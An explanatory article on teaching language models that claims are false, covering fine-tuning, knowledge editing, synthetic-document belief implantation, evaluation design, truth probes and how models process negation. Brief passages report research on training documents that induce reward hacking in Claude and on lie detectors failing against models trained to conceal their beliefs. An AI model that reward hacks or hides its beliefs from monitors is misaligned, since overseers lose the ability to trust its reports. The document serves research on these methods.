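# Teaching language models that a claim is false by fine-tuning and knowledge editing

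## What does it mean to teach a language model that something is false?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. It learns about the world from its training text, and some of what it learns is wrong or out of date. Teaching the model that a claim is false means changing the model itself so that it rejects the claim in any conversation, without a reminder. Researchers have tried to do this by training the model on sentences containing "not", by training it on documents that present the claim as false, and by directly altering a small part of its internals.

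Teaching a model that a claim is false can be hard because denying a claim requires mentioning it. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English" is a negated statement, a sentence stating that a claim does not hold. Its affirmative counterpart is the same sentence without the "not", "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English". A model trained many times on the negated statement may learn to deny the claim, or it may connect Darrieux more strongly with English. A leak occurs when the model then asserts the affirmative counterpart or relies on it to answer another question.

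### How a model learns from text

Training begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the penalty is about 4.6 if p was 0.01 and about 0.7 if p was 0.5. It doesn't depend on whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in the training text carry no true-or-false labels, and that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language.

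Training on the Darrieux sentence raises the probability of "not" after "mother tongue is" and lowers the probability of every other word, "French" as much as "English". After "is not", it raises the probability of "English". Training never singles out "English" as a wrong answer to what her mother tongue is. There is still reason to expect the model to learn more than word association, because a model that ignored negation would predict ordinary text badly. For example, a story in which the door was not locked continues differently from one in which it was. But the model has to generalise from the sentence to the denial, because the penalty does not directly train it to make that step.

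Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of texts. The training objective usually stays the same, and only the texts change. They may be many rewordings of a single sentence, or questions with example answers. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they are many documents, written by a language model, that all refer to one claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used SDF to implant false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). To teach a model that a claim is false, one can instead fine-tune it on denial documents, which state the claim and label it false.

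Knowledge editing changes a small, chosen part of the weights to alter one fact. Slocum and colleagues call this mechanistic editing, and use "knowledge editing" more broadly to include prompting and SDF. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the usual format, a triplet of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as Rome, "is located in", Italy. A good edit changes only that fact, stays within a small set of weights, holds up when the question is rephrased, and leaves the model's general quality intact. The format has a slot for a new tail entity but none for "not", which hints that its designers had replacement in mind.

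The Darrieux example comes from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records for testing edits that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They deliberately chose false facts to which the model gives low probability before the edit, so a success afterwards cannot be something the model was already ready to say. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) reprints the record for Darrieux, a French film actress born in Bordeaux. The prompt is "The mother tongue of {} is", the true answer is French and the new answer is English. It also shows the prompts that check whether the edit has changed other facts. These concern other French speakers, such as Montesquieu and Léon Blum, whose mother tongue should stay French.

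### Forgetting, silence, replacement and denial

Suppose some web pages wrongly gave Darrieux's mother tongue as English, and a model has learned the mistake. Its developer could want any of four things, which people often confuse.

The model could forget the claim. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only this. Under their strict definition, unlearning succeeds when the updated model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. The definition does not require the model to be right about Darrieux. A model trained without the pages containing the false claim might answer "French", based on her name and films. But it might also answer "English", in which case an unlearned model that answered "English" would pass.

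Stopping a model from stating a claim is a different aim from teaching it that the claim is false. A developer can train the model to answer "I don't know", lower the probability of the words that state the claim, or filter the output. Yoon and colleagues class all of these as control over behaviour, which leaves open whether the information is gone. They cite studies in which supposedly forgotten content came back after paraphrased questions, questions in other languages or a little further fine-tuning. The difference between suppressing and correcting information has already mattered in a legal dispute. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, OpenAI responded to a 2024 complaint about a public figure's date of birth by arguing that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts.

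Replacement gives the model a different claim to assert, for example that Darrieux's mother tongue is Italian. Knowledge editing normally works this way. The model will then deny that Darrieux's mother tongue is English only if it infers that someone whose mother tongue is Italian does not also have English as a mother tongue. The developer also has to choose a substitute claim, which should be true.

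Denial means that the model says the claim is false when someone asks about it, however the question is worded. For example, it should answer no to "Is Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue English?" and should object when asked to check a biography that calls her a native English speaker. Denial is in one respect the opposite of forgetting, since a model has to recognise a claim to reject it. Denial also requires more than silence, so a model that declines to discuss Darrieux's languages has not denied the claim.

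### What a denial leaves open

Logicians use the terms "contradictory" and "contrary" to distinguish denying a claim from replacing it with another. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, and contraries if they cannot both be true but may both be false. "Her mother tongue is English" and "Her mother tongue is not English" are contradictories. "Her mother tongue is English" and "Her mother tongue is French" are contraries, provided that she has only one. Learning that her mother tongue is not English therefore does not establish that it is French, since it could be Basque.

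In general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) notes, negative statements carry less information than affirmative ones: that Paris isn't the capital of Spain is true and tells a traveller very little. A small calculation shows how little. Say a model puts 90 per cent on French, 5 per cent on English and 5 per cent on all other languages together. If it then learns only that the answer is not English, English should drop to zero and every other language L should rise in proportion:

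p(L | not English) = p(L) / (1 − p(English))

French goes up to about 94.7 per cent and the rest to about 5.3. If the model had started with no information about Darrieux and spread its probability over hundreds of languages, the denial would have barely narrowed the possibilities. So a model that has learned the denial perfectly may still be unable to answer "What is her mother tongue?", and "I don't know" is then a correct reply.

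The negated statement about Darrieux is also true. If a model correctly gave French as her native language before training, it should still give that answer afterwards, so on that question the ideal result looks the same as training that had no effect.

### A "not" in the sentence, or a label beside it

A writer can deny a claim by putting the negation inside the sentence ("her mother tongue is not English") or by leaving the claim whole and rejecting it from outside the sentence ("Her mother tongue is English. This is false."). The two forms are roughly equivalent in logic, but the first is far more common in natural languages. Negation typically sits on or near the main verb, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, languages almost never have a marker at the edge of the sentence meaning "it is not the case that".

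The two forms are different training material for a model that learns by predicting tokens. The labelled version contains the affirmative counterpart word for word. A GPT-type model processes each token using only the tokens before it, as Meng and colleagues describe. When the label comes second, the model therefore has to predict "English" before any sign that the sentence is false, and ordinary next-token training raises the probability of "English". A label placed first at least lets the model associate the false claim with it, though the model may not do so.

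A trainer can also put the false claim in the prompt and train the model on the response. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* and call it model immunization. They pair each false claim with an explicit label saying it is false and a fact-checker's correction, and they describe an objective that penalises the model for endorsing the claim and rewards it for producing the correction. They say the label is essential because without it the "vaccine" would simply be misinformation in the training data.

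Neither form is the same as denying a claim. "If her mother tongue is not English, she learned it for Hollywood" contains "not" but doesn't deny anything, and a speaker can deny a claim without "not" by saying "That's a myth." *Negation, denial, and rejection* describes a long-standing consensus among philosophers that to deny a claim is to assert its negation. It also describes more recent dissenters, some of whom explain negation in terms of denial while others treat the two as separate. Whichever view is right, a model could learn to produce fluent sentences containing "not English" and still fail to say no when asked whether her mother tongue is English.

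### Two ways to train and two ways to ask

The simplest check is a cloze prompt, a sentence with a missing word that the model must supply. The training sentence and the prompt can each contain "is" or "is not", which gives four combinations. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lays them out for knowledge editing, using Darrieux as the example. A model that understood its training sentence and treated her as having only one mother tongue would answer as follows.

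| | Asked: "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is …" | Asked: "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not …" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on "… is English" | English | Any language except English |
| Trained on "… is not English" | Any language except English; French, if the model already knew that | English, though many other languages would also be true |

Liu and colleagues point out that when training and question disagree, there is no single right answer, but the edit target, the word that the edit makes the model produce (here "English"), is wrong. They therefore count how often the model answers "English" in those two cells and treat this as an error rate. In their experiments, edited models often answered "English" in all four cells.

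Some cells are more informative than others. Where both training and question contain "is not", Liu and colleagues score "English" as correct. But a model that had merely learned to say "English" whenever Darrieux comes up would also give that answer, and a model that said "Japanese" would have said something true. A leak shows in the lower left cell, because there the model has trained on a denial and the prompt invites it to complete the affirmative version. Even so, "French" in that cell is weak evidence of learning unless we know what the model answered before training, since a model that had ignored its training would say "French" too.

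### Why people want this

The most obvious reason to teach a model that a claim is false is to correct an error. Liu and colleagues give the standard case for editing, which is that models inevitably contain outdated or incorrect knowledge and retraining them is prohibitively expensive. Often a true claim can replace the false one, but sometimes there is no replacement. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted murderer of two of his own children. The invented story included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. The right correction is that he committed no such crime. The complaint asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. ChatGPT has since begun to search the web when asked about people and no longer repeats the story, though noyb objects that the false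 data may still be inside the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over as lead authority in June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in early 2026.

Countering misinformation requires the same thing on a larger scale. Raza and colleagues mixed 1,611 fact-checked false claims about politics, health and science, each with its correction, into 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs, and fine-tuned four open models on the mixture. On 200 false claims not used in training, the average rejection rate rose from 46 to 76 per cent. That is a large gain, but all 200 claims were false, so a model that had become more likely to reject any claim would also have scored better. Scores also rose by 12 points on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, which makes it less likely that this explains the whole gain. Both tests measure how readily the models reject falsehoods in general,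 not whether they now deny each of the 1,611 claims they were trained on.

Developers also write training text about the models themselves, and they want some of it to say what the models don't do. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing their Model Spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave, and found that this shaped the values the models took from later training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report that documents discussing the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to reward hack (to exploit flaws in how a task is scored) can make the behaviour more or less frequent, even when the documents contain no examples of it. A developer writing such documents will eventually want to include a sentence like "The assistant does not cheat on its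 tests". If the model learned the claim without the negation, the sentence would strengthen the trait the developer meant to rule out.

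## How can one tell whether a model has come to deny a claim?

A model can reject a claim in answer to one question and rely on it in answer to another. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull to an eighth (the real figure is a quarter). The model used this law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Either test alone would have been misleading. A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, and the reasons to rule out depend on the kind of question.

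### Seven ways to ask

Suppose a model has been trained on the sentence "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English". The easiest test is to give it the cloze prompt "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is …" and check that it assigns a low probability to "English" as the next word. But a model that has only memorised the training sentence will also pass, because it will predict "not" instead. Letting the model continue to "not English" doesn't solve this, since that also repeats the training sentence. A reworded prompt such as "At home as a child, Darrieux spoke …" is a better test because the memorised wording no longer fits.

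The open question "What is Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?" reveals a leak if a model trained to deny that it is English answers "English". The answer "French" doesn't establish a denial, because the model may have learned it before this training. To score open answers, Slocum and colleagues give a second language model a true and a false account of the subject, ask it which one the answer fits, and discard ambiguous answers. If a model has only been taught that a claim is false, "I don't know" can be a correct answer, so this rule would discard some successes. Discarding answers also affects comparisons between models that decline to answer at different rates. When asked about events after the end of its training data, the original model refused about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the fine-tuned one.

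A yes/no question asks for the denial directly, but a model that leans towards "no" will pass it. People answering surveys tend to agree with statements whatever they believe, which researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in English, German and Polish, and found that putting questions into yes/no form significantly changed models' answers. A study should therefore ask both "Is her mother tongue English?" and "Is it true that her mother tongue is not English?", and combine the results:

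D = P("no" to the affirmative question) + P("yes" to the negated question) − 1

A model that always denies the claim scores 1, and one that always asserts it scores −1. A model that answers "no" to every question with probability b scores b + (1 − b) − 1 = 0, so a constant bias cancels out. However, a model could get D = 1 without encoding anything about Darrieux, by answering "yes" whenever the question contains "not" and "no" whenever it doesn't. Asking "Is her mother tongue French?" would expose this, because the model would wrongly answer "no".

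True/false judgments have the same weakness as yes/no questions, because the model may answer "false" whatever the claim. This is most likely after training on denial documents, which repeat the word "false" many times. The test should again include both the claim and its negation, along with some other true claims.

Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge to grade the answers, but they force the model to pick an option. Slocum and colleagues offer two, one consistent with the true account and one with the false. If the options are "English" and "French", a model that has learned only that "English" is wrong can reach "French" by elimination, and a model that ignored its training may choose "French" from memory. Offering "English", "Spanish" and "neither" at least lets the model reject both languages. The order of the options should vary, in case the model favours a particular letter.

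Researchers can also set a task that depends on the claim without asking about it. To test a model on the false baking temperature of 450°F, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven. For Darrieux, one could ask for a short biography, or for advice on whether she would need a dialogue coach for a Hollywood role. A leak in such a task is easy to spot and harder to attribute to the way the question was asked. The absence of a leak is weaker evidence, because little follows from someone's mother tongue not being English.

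Mentioning a claim is not evidence that a model denies it. Slocum and colleagues asked models which false information they had recently been fine-tuned on, and on some topics the models named the implanted fact. But they named it about as often when asked for true information from the same fine-tuning. Training had made the topic prominent in the models' answers but had not led them to classify it as true or false.

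Finally, one can challenge the model's denial, for example by replying that an obituary gives Darrieux's mother tongue as English. A model that then changes its answer may be deferring to the user, so the questioner should also challenge its correct answers about other facts. Some challenges also reveal too much. Asking what is false in a text tells the model that something is, and the model may object to the wrong thing. One of Slocum and colleagues' models had learned that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had rejected it. Asked what was false in its account, the model raised a minor objection about a six-week ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

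### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues built many of these tests into a framework for measuring belief depth, which is how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in the model's original training. The framework tests whether the model uses the fact in related tasks and reasoning (generality), whether it maintains the fact under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements (internal representation).

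The study tested 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Nine were egregious, such as the inverse cube law. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other ten were false accounts of recent events, five set before the model's training data ends and five set after.

The researchers compared three methods for each fact. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they split each false account into one-sentence claims and then used AlphaEdit, which writes facts into a single layer of the model. For SDF, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

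Three tests measured generality: practical tasks like the oven code, questions about the fact's consequences, and rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted and SDF models both used the implanted facts widely, though much less in practical tasks when the fact was egregious. Mechanistic editing largely failed, often implanting one aspect of an account without producing a coherent whole.

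To test whether models would keep a false fact when challenged, Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to criticise texts containing the fact, and had Claude argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while SDF models mostly kept it, except for some egregious facts, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and let it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed sides partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases.

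Two further experiments show that direct questions can reveal little. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and varied their diversity, from paraphrases of one description to many kinds of document. Diversity had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on the tests of generality. They also told a model that had not been trained on a false account to pretend that the account was true. It scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. That is some evidence that SDF models aren't merely pretending, although a model with firmer instructions to stay in role might pass the scrutiny test too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a belief implanted by SDF is about as hard to verify as any other belief of a model, with the same doubts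 about role-play and dependence on context.

All this concerns false facts that models learned to assert. A few of the 24 are denials of something real, such as that the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025 ever took effect. But the training documents for these supply a full alternative account, so success in replacing the true account doesn't show that a model would learn a bare denial equally well. The same tests can easily be used for denials, but the scoring needs a third category, because a model may assert the claim, deny it or do neither.

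### Looking for truth inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that can test for denial without relying on the wording of a model's answers. It is trained on the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes a text. Researchers feed in sentences labelled true or false, record the activations at the last token as a vector h, and fit a vector w, called a truth direction, so that w·h is high for true sentences and low for false ones. If training has taught the model to deny a claim, the probe should now classify the claim as false and its negation as true.

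Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 statements of general knowledge. Whether facts were implanted by prompting or by SDF, the probe classified most of them as true and the real facts they replaced as false, except in the most egregious cases. Prompted models often gave up these facts when challenged, so a probe can classify a claim as true even if the model doesn't hold to it.

They then tried a stricter test, searching for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the test. They repeatedly trained a probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. The probe caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe a falsehood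 that the probe catches, because the probe may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents, such as their unusually frequent use of words expressing surprise.

A more basic objection to using truth probes on denials is that they may fail on sentences containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier probe on Meta's LLaMA 30B. It was right on 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts, depending on the layer, but on only 37 to 41 per cent of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the probe's training data raised its accuracy on the negated versions to only 53 to 60 per cent. They concluded that the probe had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences, rather than truth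 itself.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving aside the average for the topic, they model the activations as roughly

τ t_G + τ p t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is one that reverses under negation. True and false affirmative statements then differ along t_G + t_P, and true and false negated ones along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will point roughly along t_G + t_P. How well it separates negated statements depends on

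(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the general direction is stronger than t_P, the probe also works on negated sentences. If the two are equally strong, it can only guess whether a negated sentence is true, and if t_P is stronger, it labels true negated sentences false and false ones true. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on both affirmative and negated sentences to separate the two directions, and it labelled simple statements as true or false with 94 per cent accuracy.

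Later measurements fit this account. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored close to 0 on negated sentences, which means they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variation and t_G about 0.1. The two were level at layer 12, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P and the probes worked well on negated sentences too.

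The choice of model matters too. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences from six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a stronger result for a more recent model, Qwen3-32B. A general truth direction fitted before fine-tuning had a perfect score of 1.0 on affirmative and negated statements separately, and fine-tuning did not degrade the probe.

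So the objection applies only to a probe that was trained on affirmative sentences alone and then used on negated ones without a check. A study of denial should train its probe on both kinds of sentence, test it on each kind separately in the untouched model, and leave it unchanged afterwards. The format should also stay the same, because Poulis and colleagues found that adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement could sharply reduce a probe's performance.

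A probe can still score well from the wording alone. If most test sentences containing "not" are true, for example, a probe can do well by detecting "not". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, the score obtainable from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score obtainable from the whole input. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, a score of 0.6 is only a quarter of the way from floor to ceiling. Garg applied a floor based on the text alone to four well-known probing studies, including one on truth, and found that the text largely explained the results behind some of their claims, while other claims held up.

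Beliefs are even harder to detect in models trained to conceal them. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 such models, whose hidden beliefs were visible in their written reasoning. Every activation-based detector did much worse on them than on models merely prompted to lie, and Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A probe is therefore best used alongside questions and tasks.

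### What to compare the trained model with

These scores mean little without a comparison to the original model, which may already reject the claim. The original model should therefore answer every question first. The best claims to use are ones it asserts or is unsure about, because a claim it already rejects leaves no room for improvement.

A second copy of the model should be trained on the same examples with the "not" removed. If the two copies answer alike, the training has taught an association between Darrieux and English, and the negation has made no difference. Without the second copy, one cannot tell whether a change in the answers comes from the negation or from training on any text that mentions her.

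Researchers should also test the model before training, with the training text in its prompt. If the model then denies the claim, it can interpret the denial and apply it, so a failure after training comes from what the training taught. If it doesn't deny the claim, the problem may be in the text or the question.

Detecting blanket denial requires testing unrelated claims in the same format as the main test. These should include true and false claims about both Darrieux and other people. *Social Priors* combines this check with the first. It fine-tuned models on four different descriptions of the world, took each model's probe score on claims from its own world, and subtracted its average score on claims from the other three. It then compared the result with the same difference in the untouched model. A general drift towards "true" or "false" would cancel out in the subtraction.

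### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model has mistakenly learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and researchers fine-tune a copy on "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English" and close rewordings. They run each test 100 times. The table gives the percentage of responses that fit a model denying the claim, except in the last row.

| Test | Untouched | Trained on "is English" | Denial in the prompt | Trained on "is not English" |
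| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloze: next word is not "English" | 12 | 2 | 96 | 97 |
| Open question: answer is not "English" | 15 | 3 | 95 | 14 |
| Yes/no: right in both polarities | 10 | 2 | 93 | 9 |
| True/false: right on the claim and its negation | 11 | 3 | 92 | 12 |
| Multiple choice: "neither" over English and Spanish | 9 | 2 | 90 | 10 |
| Biography: does not make her a native English speaker | 20 | 5 | 94 | 18 |
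| Dialogue: rejects the claim and holds to it when challenged | 6 | 1 | 88 | 7 |
| Control: accepts true claims about other people | 95 | 94 | 95 | 94 |

The model scored well on the cloze test mostly by repeating its training sentence. In 95 of the 97 passes, its next two words were "not English". On every other test of the claim, it did about as well as the untouched model. It answered "yes" to the affirmative question 88 per cent of the time and to the negated one 90 per cent of the time, which gives D = 0.12 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.02. Its answers therefore hardly depended on whether the question was affirmative or negated.

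With the denial in its prompt, the same model passed nearly every test, so it could understand the denial. The last row rules out blanket denial. We can't tell from these figures whether training on the negated statement also strengthened the false claim, because the model already asserted it almost every time before training. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with a claim the model was initially undecided about.

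## Do models understand negation when they read it?

Some tests of denial put a "not" in the question. For example, a model trained on "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English" might complete "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not …" with "English". The training may have linked the word to her so strongly that the model produces it whatever the question, or the model may have missed the "not", as it would with any other fact. Models without this training also miss negations, so researchers who ignore this will attribute existing errors to the training. How often models miss negations depends heavily on the task. Current models often fail when they have to produce an answer to a negated question, but rarely when they have to judge whether a simple negated statement is true.

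### Birds cannot fly

The best-known early evidence comes from *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2020). The study added "not" or a similar word to prompts from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that test which facts a model can recall, and compared the completions. BERT-large, an early Google model that fills in missing words, completed both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly", and gave "fly" a higher probability after "cannot". On the largest group of about 20,000 facts, BERT-large's first choice was the same with and without the negation 45 per cent of the time. For one version of ELMo, an older model, the figure was 89 per cent.

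A changed answer did not always show that a model understood the negation. BERT's completions of "was not born in" prompts about birth years almost never matched its completions of the affirmative versions, but they were often nonsense. It did better with "The capital of X is not …", which it continued with words like "known" or "listed", as a human writer might. The prompts also gave the models no way to decline to answer. Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly chose words that tend to occur with the subject and ignored the negation. They suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text, though a BERT model they trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences still generalised poorly.

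Larger models did not solve the problem at first. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 3,360 prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of …" and measured how much of the probability on their top guesses went to listed wrong answers, such as "painkiller". The share was 0.08 for a model with 6 billion weights, 0.17 for GPT-3 (175 billion weights), and 0.20 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Errors became much more common when the affirmative sentence came first, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of …", because the models tended to repeat what they had just read.

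InstructGPT did much better when it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another than when it had to complete sentences. On four such tests involving negation, it was right 55 to 77 per cent of the time, against 27 to 53 per cent for GPT-3. So training to follow instructions improved judgments about negation, while completions got slightly worse. Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT had done well in a small trial.

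### Asking for an answer that is not the answer

The problem with completions persists in 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation ("not", "n't", "never" or "by no means"), such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?". The prompts come from six existing benchmarks: two on factual recall, two on reasoning about invented people and places, and two on pictures. The researchers gave the model each prompt separately. They then counted how often it repeated its answer when the question was negated, looking only at questions it had answered correctly without the negation. This table shows the percentage of repeated answers, overall and for the two benchmarks on factual recall.

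| Model | All tasks | Factual questions | Unfinished factual sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61 | 59 | 86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53 | 42 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 32 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47 | 45 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 57 | 87 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54 | 44 | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 45 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 34 | 49 |

The first six models are open and the last two are commercial. Neither commercial model is its developer's most capable, so the strongest models may do better. At least within the Gemma family, larger models repeated themselves less, the opposite of the 2023 trend. Every model did worse on unfinished sentences ("The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not …") than on questions. The two benchmarks cover different facts, so format may not fully explain the gap, but most studies of knowledge editing use unfinished sentences.

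When the models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. They repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Repetition was also more likely because the models tended to give the same reply to many negated questions of one type. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" to "What is not the capital of …?" will be right when asked about Spain but wrong when asked about France.

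These figures probably overstate how often models misread ordinary sentences. Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of India?", and a reader might reasonably assume the "not" was a mistake. Yoon and colleagues screened the questions for grammar, ambiguity and the scope of the negation, but deliberately kept unnatural ones. A model that answers "New Delhi" may have processed the "not" correctly but treated it as a mistake. The figures are just as useful as a baseline, because editing studies ask equally odd questions.

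### What "not" does inside the network

In each layer of a language model, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then transform the information at each token. Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" by running a model on a question with and without the word and copying parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. They did most of this work on Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, using cases where the model had answered the negated question correctly.

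In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the effect of "not" passes first to the words "the capital of", at around layers 8 to 11, and from there to the last token, where the answer forms, at around layers 22 to 25. There it shifts the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting that direction brought the original answer back in up to 49 per cent of cases. The shift changes three things in the later layers:

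- Heads that look up the answer pay less attention to "Spain", which weakens "Madrid".
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain neurons raise the probability of a favourite city, such as "Paris", which is often the same city whatever the original answer was.

The "not" makes "Madrid" less likely and another answer more likely, but the model still answers "Madrid" if its lead was large enough. Nothing in this process uses the knowledge that Madrid is the capital to rule it out. When the model wrongly repeated its answer, the same changes were present but weaker. In one head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 per cent when the model succeeded, but only from 38 to 17 per cent when it failed. Doubling the change in 256 selected neurons stopped the repetition in about 41 per cent of failed cases.

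The evidence is weaker on two points. Subtracting the shared direction at a fixed layer had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B and a small effect in Qwen3.5 9B, though strengthening the selected heads and neurons reduced repetition in all four models tested. Yoon and colleagues also did not find that the heads supported the original answer more strongly in failed cases, so it is still unclear why confident answers are harder to change.

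*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models with around 7 billion weights each. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. The study gave them 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …" and compared the scores they assigned to a right answer, such as "dog", and a wrong one, such as "frog". The models scored the right answer higher in 92 to 97 per cent of affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58 per cent of negated ones. Adding the negation shifted the scores towards the right answer at least 95 per cent of the time, but about half the time the shift was too small to put the right answer ahead.

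Zhou and colleagues trace part of this failure to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often appear with "amphibian" regardless of the "not". When they blocked that attention from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. They chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

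They also found that the models both suppress the negated idea and promote alternatives to it. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output for "not a gas" promoted the word "solid", and for "not in Asia" it promoted "America". A second language model, used as a judge, found this kind of promotion in over 80 per cent of prompts, and suppression of words related to the negated idea in just over 30 per cent. Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role. The difference may come from the prompts. "Not a gas" leaves only a few possibilities, so a model can represent them directly, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city, and the model produces a default answer. "Her mother tongue is not English" is closer to the Spain example.

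### Training a model to push harder

If "not" fails because it pushes too weakly, one could train the model to push harder. Yoon and colleagues call their method for this Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Let z be the logits for the original question and z′ those for the negated one. ALiT exaggerates the change between them:

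target = z + β(z′ − z), with β at least 1

The method multiplies the change that negation makes to each token's score by a factor β. It uses the smallest β at which some other token beats the original answer by as much as the original answer first led the runner-up. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and negation changes the scores to 8 and 7. "Madrid" still leads, but by 1 instead of 4. To turn its original lead of 4 into a deficit of 4, the lead must fall by 8 instead of 3, so β is 8/3. Adding the multiplied changes to the original scores gives targets of about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". The model is trained to match the resulting probabilities on the negated question, with a penalty for changing its answers to the original one.

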